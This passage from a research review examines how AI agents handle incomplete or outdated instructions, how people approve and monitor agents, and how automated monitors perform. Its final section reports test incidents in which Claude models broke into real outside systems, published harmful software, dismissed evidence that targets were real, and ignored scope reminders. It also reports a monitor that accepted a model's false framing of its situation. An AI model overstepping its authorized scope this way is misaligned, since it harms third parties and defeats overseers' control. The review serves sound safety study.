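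The storage system could likewise block the deletion of a finance folder until the administrator approves, even if the agent had lost the rule or was inclined to ignore it. No simple check can enforce the broader instruction to keep everything staff still need, so the harness would have to keep resending that instruction to the agent.

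## Experiments on AI agents whose instructions are incomplete or out of date

An agent can remember all of its instructions and still do harm, because the administrator left something out or a colleague has changed the storage since Friday. To avoid this, it has to notice that something is missing or no longer true, judge what the administrator would now want, and stop to ask if it can't tell. It may be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might notice the customer records but delete them anyway because their folder is on the list. Researchers often point out the problem to the agent, or ask the administrator for it, so they can measure something else, which makes their results easy to misread.

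### Supplying missing information partway through

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly a correction loses its value once an agent has started work. They used 84 tasks whose instructions lacked some information. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, had made the tasks by removing a goal, an input, a constraint or some background context from complete instructions. They also ran agents on each version to see whether the gap mattered. In 37 of the 84 tasks, the missing information made the agent fail, and in 28 it led to a valid result that the user hadn't intended. In the other 19, the agent managed without the information.

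Gulati and colleagues ran each task with complete instructions, with some information missing throughout, and with that information supplied partway through. They supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the same model needed with complete instructions. It arrived as an ordinary message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so these results don't depend on whether they noticed that information was missing. The experiment covered four models and just over 6,000 runs.

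The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use real software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains bugs to fix in real programs.

| Missing information | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
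| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, correcting the goal after 10% of the run helped almost as much as correcting it at the start, but by 70% it didn't help at all. These results come from only 18 task-model pairs, of which 14 succeeded when the correction came at 10% and 9 when it came at 30%. The runs were only 6 to 20 actions long, so a correction at 10% came at the first or second action, and one at 70% came between the fourth and the fourteenth.

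Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying missing inputs can wait until about halfway through a task. The MCP-Atlas results support this only weakly. Supplying an input 30% or 50% of the way through raised success from 0.33 to 0.36, or about one more success in 28 pairings. The SWE-Bench Pro results support it better, with an input supplied halfway through raising success from 0.63 to 0.79. Supplying missing constraints also remained somewhat useful throughout the task on that benchmark. On MCP-Atlas, agents did equally badly with and without the missing constraint (0.12), so a late correction had no lost performance to recover.

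The paper's abstract goes further and states that any correction after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The coding results contradict this, because even a goal supplied 90% of the way through raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. Late inputs on MCP-Atlas fit the claim, but by a margin of about two pairings, which could easily be chance. The coding results may overstate the benefit of late corrections, because some of those repairs took only one action, so all five timings fell on that same action. A third set of tasks, simulated office work called TheAgentCompany, was too hard to settle the question, and correcting the goal there made no measurable difference at any point.

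In every case, the missing fact was true from the start, and nothing else changed during the run. The curves therefore show how late a person can repair an incomplete instruction, but they don't show how long a complete instruction stays valid.

### Work the agent cannot take back

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. Let V(t) be how much a correction at time t improves the chance of success, and C(t) the share of the work that the agent has already committed to the wrong assumption. Then

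V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 - C(t))

On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal from the start raised performance from 0.40 to 0.80, a gain of 0.40. If the agent has already committed half the work, a correction can recover at most half of that gain, or 0.20. A correction at 30% of the run produced a measured gain of 0.10, which is consistent with up to three-quarters of the work being committed by then. This limit may also explain why the effect of a correction depends on the kind of information it supplies. A goal shapes nearly everything an agent does from its first action, whereas a missing input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by exploring.

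The paper defines C(t) as the fraction of actions so far that depended on the missing information. Under this definition, C(t) is 100% after the first action if that action depended on the missing information, so a correction would be worthless with nearly the whole task still ahead. The bound makes more sense if C(t) is a share of the whole task and includes only what the agent can't undo or redo. By the 90% mark on SWE-Bench Pro, agents had taken about ten actions with no counterpart in the runs with complete instructions. Correcting the goal at that point still recovered two-thirds of the lost success, probably because an agent can edit a file again.

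An agent can take many steps without committing the user to much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the agent changed the outside world only twice, by renaming an account and by sending a message to the wrong person. If the user had corrected the agent before either change, they would have lost little, however many steps it had already taken.

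The administrator could have the agent survey the folders all weekend and delete nothing until Sunday night. Anyone who realized on Saturday that the payroll program needs one of the files could still save it. But waiting also gives colleagues more time to move files into the folders. If the agent had deleted the folder at five past six on Friday, it would have finished before the customer records arrived. Postponing irreversible actions protects against instructions that were wrong from the start, but it also raises the risk of acting on outdated ones, unless the agent checks each folder again just before deleting it.

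A correction also has to reach the agent in time. In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, hands parts of a job to other agents and can change their instructions only after they finish. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance that such a correction comes in time. Suppose a part lasts H steps, its instructions go wrong at a random moment, and the damage can be repaired for only d steps afterwards. A correction at the end comes in time only if the instructions went wrong during the last d steps, so the chance is d/H. With 100 steps and a repair window of 10, it is 10%.

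The same arithmetic applies to an administrator who first checks the clean-up at six on Monday morning, 60 hours after approving it. The chance of being in time is again 10% if deleted files are recoverable for six hours, and 100% if they are recoverable for thirty days.

Feng and colleagues instead let the subordinate agents pause at any step and request new instructions, which raised success by an average of 9.1% over the best alternative on three benchmarks. However, the orchestrator answers these requests, and it may have no more information than its subordinate about what the person wants.

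### Whether agents ask

In a separate study of 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues gave three models office tasks with missing information and let them ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude asked its first 50% of the way through.

The models' prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and told them to use the question tool, so they might have asked less without that warning. The sessions don't show that asking earlier would have helped, because they used the same office tasks on which correcting the goal made no difference at any point. Asking more often wasn't associated with success either. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude 11%.

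Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built a harder test of whether agents ask for help when they need it. They took 300 programming and database tasks that good models could already do and put three to five gaps into each. Some gaps were missing facts, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Others were ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. People checked that nobody could guess the answers or find them in the files. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about the gaps.

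When given all the information they needed, the four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks. When they had to identify missing information and ask for it, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks.

Trinh and colleagues score the asking itself with two numbers. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. They combine them as

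2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

so that an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with fifty questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, and scores about 15%. The GPT models tended to miss gaps and start work without asking. On the database tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro found more of them, but nearly two-thirds of its questions missed the point.

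In one of their side experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to rely on the written task. An administrator who asks on Friday evening whether the agent has any questions, before it has seen the folders, will hear few of the questions that matter. Letting the agent look through the folders for an hour first, without permission to change anything, should bring out more of them while somebody is still there to answer.

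Newer models have done much better. In the current results table for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 is first at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77% and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%. Opus 4.6 scores 38% there, against about 24% in the original paper, so the testing has probably changed and only scores within the table can safely be compared. Within the table, the leading score is about twice that of Opus 4.6. Scale also reports that a model trained only on database tasks became better at asking for help in programming tasks, which suggests that developers can train agents to ask for help in general.

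These scores count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, but the administrator has only one weekend, and so one attempt. Muse Wonder's 80% over three attempts implies a success rate between about 41% and 80% on a single attempt. The rate would be about 41% if it had the same chance on every task, and 80% if it always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

The models in Gulati's timing experiment are out of date too. With complete instructions, the best scores Scale Labs now lists are 88% on MCP Atlas and 99% on a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro. Gulati and colleagues argue that their curves reflect the tasks more than the models, because different models succeeded in much the same cases. But this would also happen if some tasks were easier than others. A better model may well succeed after a correction that came too late for GPT-5.2. No model can recover a permanently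 deleted file, though, so the bound still applies to irreversible work.

### A world that changes by itself

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which other people send messages, appointments change, and time passes while the model is thinking, whereas in most agent benchmarks nothing happens unless the agent acts. The agent in *Gaia2* works in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. It succeeds if the changes it makes match those in a reference solution written by people.

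Three of the benchmark's seven scenario groups are most relevant to outdated instructions. In the adaptability scenarios, events during the task require the agent to act differently. The ambiguity scenarios contain impossible, contradictory or unclear requests, which the agent should ask about. In the time scenarios, the agent has to act by a deadline, for example by ordering a taxi if nobody has replied within three minutes. The execution scenarios, which are long but straightforward jobs, serve as a comparison.

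| Scenarios solved on one attempt | Execution | Adaptability | Ambiguity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 69% | 40% | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (with reasoning) | 62% | 42% | 27% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 18% | 18% | 7% |

The system notified the agents of important events, so the adaptability scores don't measure how well agents notice on their own that a premise has failed. In the example that Froger and colleagues give, the user also tells the agent in advance to update the calendar if a friend suggests another time for a viewing. Military planners would call this a branch, an alternative prepared in advance. Carrying it out is useful but doesn't require much judgment about what the user would want.

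To separate the effect of elapsed time from that of the task, Froger and colleagues reran the time scenarios without counting the time the models spent generating their answers. GPT-5's score rose from 0% to 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4's, without extended reasoning, from 8% to 27%. The tasks were the same, so slow thinking had caused much of the failure. Most of these failures were missed deadlines, but slow thinking can also let an authorization lapse before the agent acts. If an agent opens a folder, reasons about it for five minutes and then deletes it, a colleague could add a file in the meantime. The storage system can remove that gap by comparing the folder with Friday's list and deleting it in a single operation.

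Current scores are hard to find. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still had no entry later than September 2025. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four groups of scenarios, in English and ten other languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest-scoring of its three leading commercial models, solved 62% in at least one of three attempts. That isn't comparable with the scores above, which are for single attempts with different software around the model. But agents still found adaptability and ambiguity harder than search and execution, and ambiguity hardest of all. This order was the same across languages.

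Caciolai and colleagues also found that the grading penalizes harmless self-corrections. An agent that books the wrong time and then fixes it can fail even though the calendar ends up right. The benchmark may therefore underrate agents that catch their own mistakes. Future scores may instead overrate agents, because developers have begun to train on the public scenarios. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) used some of them for training and tested on others with the same apps and tools. A model that has practised in this phone environment could improve there without getting better at noticing changes in a company's storage.

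### When users change their minds

Sometimes the world stays the same and the person wants something else. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, took 165 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a map service, and rewrote the requests so that the user began with the wrong one. After the agent had taken about 60% of the actions it needed for the initial request, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or dropped a requirement. The researchers then compared the outcome with what happened when the agent never received the message. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models:

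| The user | Success if the agent is told | If it is not told |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a requirement | 55% | 13% |
| Corrects a mistake | 54% | 2% |
| Drops a requirement | 52% | 30% |

The right-hand column shows that the harm from an outdated instruction depends on what has changed. Agents that followed a requirement the user no longer cared about often still got an acceptable result, but agents that didn't know the user had corrected a mistake almost never did. In the clean-up, an agent that hasn't been told it may now delete the finance files will only free up less space.

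Agents sometimes failed to apply a change even after the user told them about it. In one example, the user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to a university, then changes the starting point. An agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the form, and so give an answer for the wrong journey. An administrator who sends a change on Saturday should therefore ask for a new backbrief that lists which remaining actions will now be different.

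Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came after 20% of the actions and in 57% when it came after 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell slightly, from 47% to 42%. The commitment bound can accommodate both these results and the seemingly contradictory steep decline on MCP-Atlas. Clicking through a website commits an agent to very little, and a strong model may use what it has learned about the site by the time the correction arrives. The effect of a late correction depends on the work and the delay, and can differ between models doing the same work.

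### Which skill each test measures

| Test | Noticing | Judging what the person wants | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late corrections (Gulati and colleagues) | No, the message points out the gap | No, the message states it | No, the agent can't ask |
| 300 sessions (Gulati and colleagues) | Partly, the prompt warns of gaps | No | Yes, after encouragement |
| HiL-Bench (Trinh and colleagues) | Yes, for gaps present from the start | No, the answers can't be guessed | Yes, after encouragement |
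| Gaia2 adaptability (Froger and colleagues) | Partly, notifications report events | Partly | No |
| Gaia2 ambiguity (Froger and colleagues) | Yes, for faults in the request | Little | Yes |
| Changed requests (Zou and colleagues) | No, the user announces the change | Little, the user states the new wish | No |

Judgment is the least tested of the three. In HiL-Bench, an agent that guesses what the person wants fails, because the researchers kept only gaps that nobody could fill by guessing. This makes the scoring clear-cut, but it leaves out cases like those Shattuck tested with officers, in which a subordinate who understood the purpose could work out an acceptable action alone. An agent trained heavily on such tests might learn to ask about everything it can't look up, even when the person is asleep.

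The best evidence on whether agents notice gaps in their instructions also concerns gaps that were there from the start. An agent could find all of these on Friday evening and still miss Saturday's move, because it has no reason to recheck a folder. The simulated phone would notify the agent of the change, but the storage system in the clean-up sends no notifications.

Froger and colleagues' software lets researchers choose which events the agent is notified of, so they could run the same scenario with and without the notification, as in the test proposed earlier for the clean-up agent. Researchers could also leave out the user's instructions for handling the change, and make the user slow to answer. In HiL-Bench the simulated colleague replies as soon as the agent asks, which tests whether the agent knows when to ask but not what it does while it waits. The clean-up agent might have to wait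 until Monday for a reply, and even a good question does not protect the customer records if the agent asks it on Sunday morning, gets no answer and deletes the folder an hour later.

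## How people approve, watch and interrupt AI agents

When an agent shows its plan or asks before acting, a person can prevent a mistake, but only if they read what it shows them and can tell whether something is wrong.

### Approving a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people do better when they take part in an agent's planning or check its actions. In a simulation, 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks. For each task, the assistant wrote a plan, then turned each step into one action. About half of the participants could edit the plan, and the others had to accept it. Within each group, about half checked and could correct every action, and the rest let the assistant run. The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

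The table shows how often the result was right:

| Task | Plan | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Change alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
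| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages could be due to chance. Editing improved the flawed currency plan, but it made all three correct plans worse on average. Checking each action helped with the trip, where the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, but more than three-quarters of the people who checked still got a wrong result. Participants involved in both stages found the work more demanding.

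Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Those who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed and correct ones at the same average rate, 87%, so their answers gave almost no indication of whether a plan was sound.

The currency plan was flawed but looked right. The user wanted to make two transactions, and the plan put both in the same step. Because the assistant took only one action per step, it left one transaction out. Anyone who compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit, but at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it.

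He and colleagues counted a judgment as right only if the person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. By that standard, only 3% to 27% of judgments about the flawed plans were right, depending on the task and group. This standard is too harsh on some participants, because the flawed credit card plan led to the correct result in 78% of its fully automatic runs. The trip plan was correct but failed in 94% of its own. Even someone who reads a plan carefully may not be able to predict how well the agent will carry it out.

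The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than current ones, so its success rates are out of date. The participants were paid volunteers with none of their own money at stake. Nothing in the simulation changed between approval and action, so the experiment is evidence about people misunderstanding what they approve, not about lapsed authorizations.

Developers seem more willing to reject plans for their own projects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, presents. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. Participants in the study by He and colleagues were active too, as 104 of the 121 who could edit plans changed at least one.

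### Fatigue from repeated requests

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, put the rate at 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% deserved refusal. To measure attention, researchers have to insert a request that the user should refuse.

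Anthropic commissioned a test of whether people refuse dangerous requests, using 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. At 5%, a person would need about twenty independent checks on average to notice a fault, however well timed the checks were.

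Fatigue probably explains part of the decline, but people who approve quickly may also be more likely to reach fifty requests. The testers had little to lose if a command destroyed something, so a company's own staff might be more careful. But the planted commands looked dangerous, whereas a Sunday request to delete a folder on Friday's list would look routine, so an administrator who approved every deletion separately could easily approve the one that destroys the customer records.

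In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the rate was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without looking closely (70%) than those who did not (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code tended to be more careful, perhaps because the comparison gave them something concrete to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research on security warnings that displaying a request doesn't ensure that people understand it.

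Anthropic's solution is to have another model approve or block each action, and in August it made this check the default for individual and team subscribers. The check blocked 89% of the commands used in the experiment. The testers refused only six commands that the model missed, so blocking those too would have raised the figure to just 89.6%. The gap between the model and the testers is too large to dismiss just because Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default.

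The automated check is weaker at judging what a person has authorized. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

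That version also received only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations and the results of its commands so that neither could mislead the check. In the weekend clean-up, such a check would receive Friday's instruction and Sunday's deletion, but not the listing that included the customer records. It could judge whether the deletion followed the instruction, but not whether the instruction's premise still held. Anthropic has since begun giving the check the current state of a project before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes. An administrator would need something similar for folders, such as a comparison with Friday's list.

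### How long agents run

Many users have turned off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

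The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The typical action therefore came within a minute of the user's latest message, although it may have relied on an instruction from much earlier in the session. Turn length is a poor measure of how much people delegate, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

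*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports newer but similar figures, from almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. These developers were early adopters, so the difference from Anthropic's figures may reflect who they were as much as any change over time.

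The lead time was longer in steps than these medians might suggest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 and found that each user message led to about ten actions on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Messages from people who knew more about the task led to more actions, about twelve for experts and five for novices.

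Users are also assigning larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of users gave its coding agent, Codex, at least one task that would take a person over an hour. Like METR's time horizon, this figure is based on how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent ran.

Anthropic's figures on turns, automatic approval and actions per message cover only interactive Claude Code sessions, not runs that people start from a script or a schedule, which Anthropic acknowledges are a substantial share of use. Anthropic also sampled almost a million single actions by agents that its customers had built, but could not link them into whole runs. Those agents could well include one working through a weekend, so the usage data are weakest for the lead times at which people have the least chance to intervene.

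### Different oversight or less of it

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's internal records are consistent with this. Between August and December 2025, employees went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

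The same records could mean that oversight is getting weaker. Even experienced users leave the agent alone in about 91% of turns, and interruptions often have little to do with preventing harm. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements.

Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who delegate more to agents compensate in other ways, and found none. They asked developers how much independence they gave agents in eleven kinds of work and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more independence was associated with less scrutiny. More independence was not associated with greater use of any safeguard. The data are self-reported, and the survey can't show that delegating more made developers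 less careful.

Baumann and colleagues also argue that autonomy is growing faster than oversight. In their records, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months, while the rate of interruptions stayed about the same. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 4.5%. Anthropic had found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted, so the balance seems to depend on who is using the agent and how researchers count a question. Users corrected the agent or reported a failure after about 46% of turns, so many were clearly checking results, but only after the agent had acted.

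Experience may not explain the trend Anthropic reports. The automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the article appeared five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so these users may have differed from others from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more correction, and that the default settings steered new users towards approving each action.

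Counting approvals and interruptions can't test either explanation, because the counts don't show how many harmful actions people let through. Researchers could randomly assign the same users to approve each action or to watch an agent that approves its own, then insert simulated harmful actions and measure the share that people stop before they would have taken effect. If watching prevents as much harm as approving each action, oversight has changed form, and if it prevents less, oversight has weakened. The researchers should insert some actions in the first minute and others after an hour, since people may stop watching. Some should be dangerous in themselves, and others harmful only because something has changed since the user gave the instruction.

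If approving each action catches only about 14% of dangerous commands, as in the test with 1,053 people, then people who give it up lose little protection. The argument that oversight weakens when they do is therefore less persuasive, but this doesn't show that watching works any better. The comparison hardly matters for the weekend clean-up, because nobody is watching at three on Sunday morning.

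### What developers do before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and identified four forms of oversight. Before a run, developers set up controls on the agent and plan the work with it. They monitor it while it runs and review the results afterwards. For the weekend clean-up, the administrator could restrict the agent's login to the forty folders and ask for a backbrief on Friday, then inspect the storage on Monday. Nobody would monitor the run, so the Friday precautions and the Monday review would have to make up for that.

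The developers struggled to understand agent-written code when reviewing it, and sometimes treated passing tests as proof that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

Most of the interviewees had years of experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Less experienced users may well find oversight harder. Seventeen interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. The survey is more useful for that. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, 53% said they restricted its access, and only 20% said they logged or audited its actions. Without a log, an administrator who finds customer records missing may be unable to tell whether or when the agent deleted them.

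Developers in the survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). They most wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). All of these checkpoints depend on events rather than elapsed time. But an agent that doesn't realize it has misunderstood an instruction won't stop to ask about it.

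### Finding the decisions nobody saw

If people approve plans they don't fully understand and seldom read the log, another model might review the run and point out the choices they need to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AgentMonBench, which has three parts of 100 examples each. The paper tests eight models as monitors, first with the original material and then with a version that groups related evidence and links it to its source.

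| What the monitor had to find | Original material | Organized evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in a program that an incomplete task description doesn't mention | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| Changes that contradict the description but pass the existing tests | 0.17 to 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.61 |
| A choice by an agent that its user later objected to | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and each range covers all eight models. The three parts use different measures, so scores are comparable within a row but not between rows.

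The second part tests the shortcut that Dhanorkar and colleagues found, treating passing tests as proof. The researchers altered working programs in 500 places and confirmed that the existing tests still passed each time, so a developer who took this shortcut would have accepted every alteration. The best monitor scored 0.61 for locating the code responsible, far better than accepting everything, but it still missed a lot.

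The third part is closest to reviewing a real run. Sun and colleagues took sessions from Baumann and colleagues' collection in which a user had objected to an important decision the agent made. They gave the monitor the record up to, but not including, the objection. In one example, an agent clearing up after a session deletes saved data that the user may have wanted to keep. The best monitors pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of cases.

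Longer records were harder. With the original material, the average rate for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of records to 42% in the longest third. Organizing the evidence raised the rate for the longest third to about 53%. The records in this part averaged about 54,000 tokens, while a weekend's work could run to millions.

These examples may also be easier than the cases that matter most, because they could include only choices that a user had noticed and questioned. Sun and colleagues also attached their monitor to Codex for five research tasks based on known problems, and each time it flagged an issue that the agent had not otherwise disclosed. In one task, the agent had added validation data to its training set, which made its results look better than they were. These five selected cases show that this kind of review can work, but not how often it would.

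A reviewer can therefore catch some of what a hurried approval missed, but not reliably enough to replace a careful approval. A later review also can't restore what the agent has permanently deleted. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, relying mostly on a model that classified them from limited context. At that rate, a run of 600 actions would include about five irreversible ones. A monitor could help more if it reviewed the run before each of those five and held the action until someone had looked at any problems it flagged.

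## Incidents in which AI agents acted on lapsed or mistaken authority

In 2026 Anthropic ran some of its cybersecurity tests on the mistaken assumption that nothing the agent did could affect the outside world. Few people who believed that would arrange a review before each irreversible action.

### Tests that reached real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organizations. Anthropic had authorized each model to break into a target machine in a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. But the test environments, which an outside firm had built, had a live internet connection that neither company knew about.

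The seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which was ample time to step in, but nobody did. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test, and did not find the earliest incident, from January, until August.

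Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the simulated target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. Its written reasoning described the company as real but assumed that it belonged to the exercise. It went on to download and alter user records. Anthropic later reran the model from points in this record, adding different information each time:

| Information added | Reruns in which the model acted on the real company's system |
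|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model had already accepted that the company was real, so evidence of this made no difference. It had never checked whether it had permission. Under agency law, a human agent with the same information would probably have lost authority at that point.

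Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1%. It tended to treat signs of a real system as proof that the simulation was elaborate. When Anthropic added stronger evidence just before the model committed to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when a line explicitly stated that it had reached the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

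The prompt had stated as fact that there was no internet connection. An administrator who writes that the folders "hold only test data" may likewise lead an agent to explain away the customer records. It might be safer to write that the folders held only test data at six on Friday and to tell the agent to check again. Nobody compared the two wordings here, and Mythos 5's response to contrary evidence suggests that better wording would not always be enough.

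In the third incident, an unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, but the task continued, so the model looked for the machine elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system. When Anthropic reran this part with an instruction that the model could give up without penalty if the environment failed, it always gave up within four turns of finding the target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the run, but the command didn't work. The model tried seven more times and in the meantime broke into an outsider's machine.

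Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in its record, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The decline was far steeper than in the laboratory experiments on stated limits, perhaps because here the model was already doing the forbidden work.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began. It has since added monitors that end a run if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet, set stricter requirements for outside partners, and begun testing models on tasks that have no permitted solution. In one such simulated test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But newer models are not always better. In September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported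 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

A monitor can also accept the model's account of its situation. One monitor that Anthropic already used to review finished runs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

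### Correcting the premise in a replay

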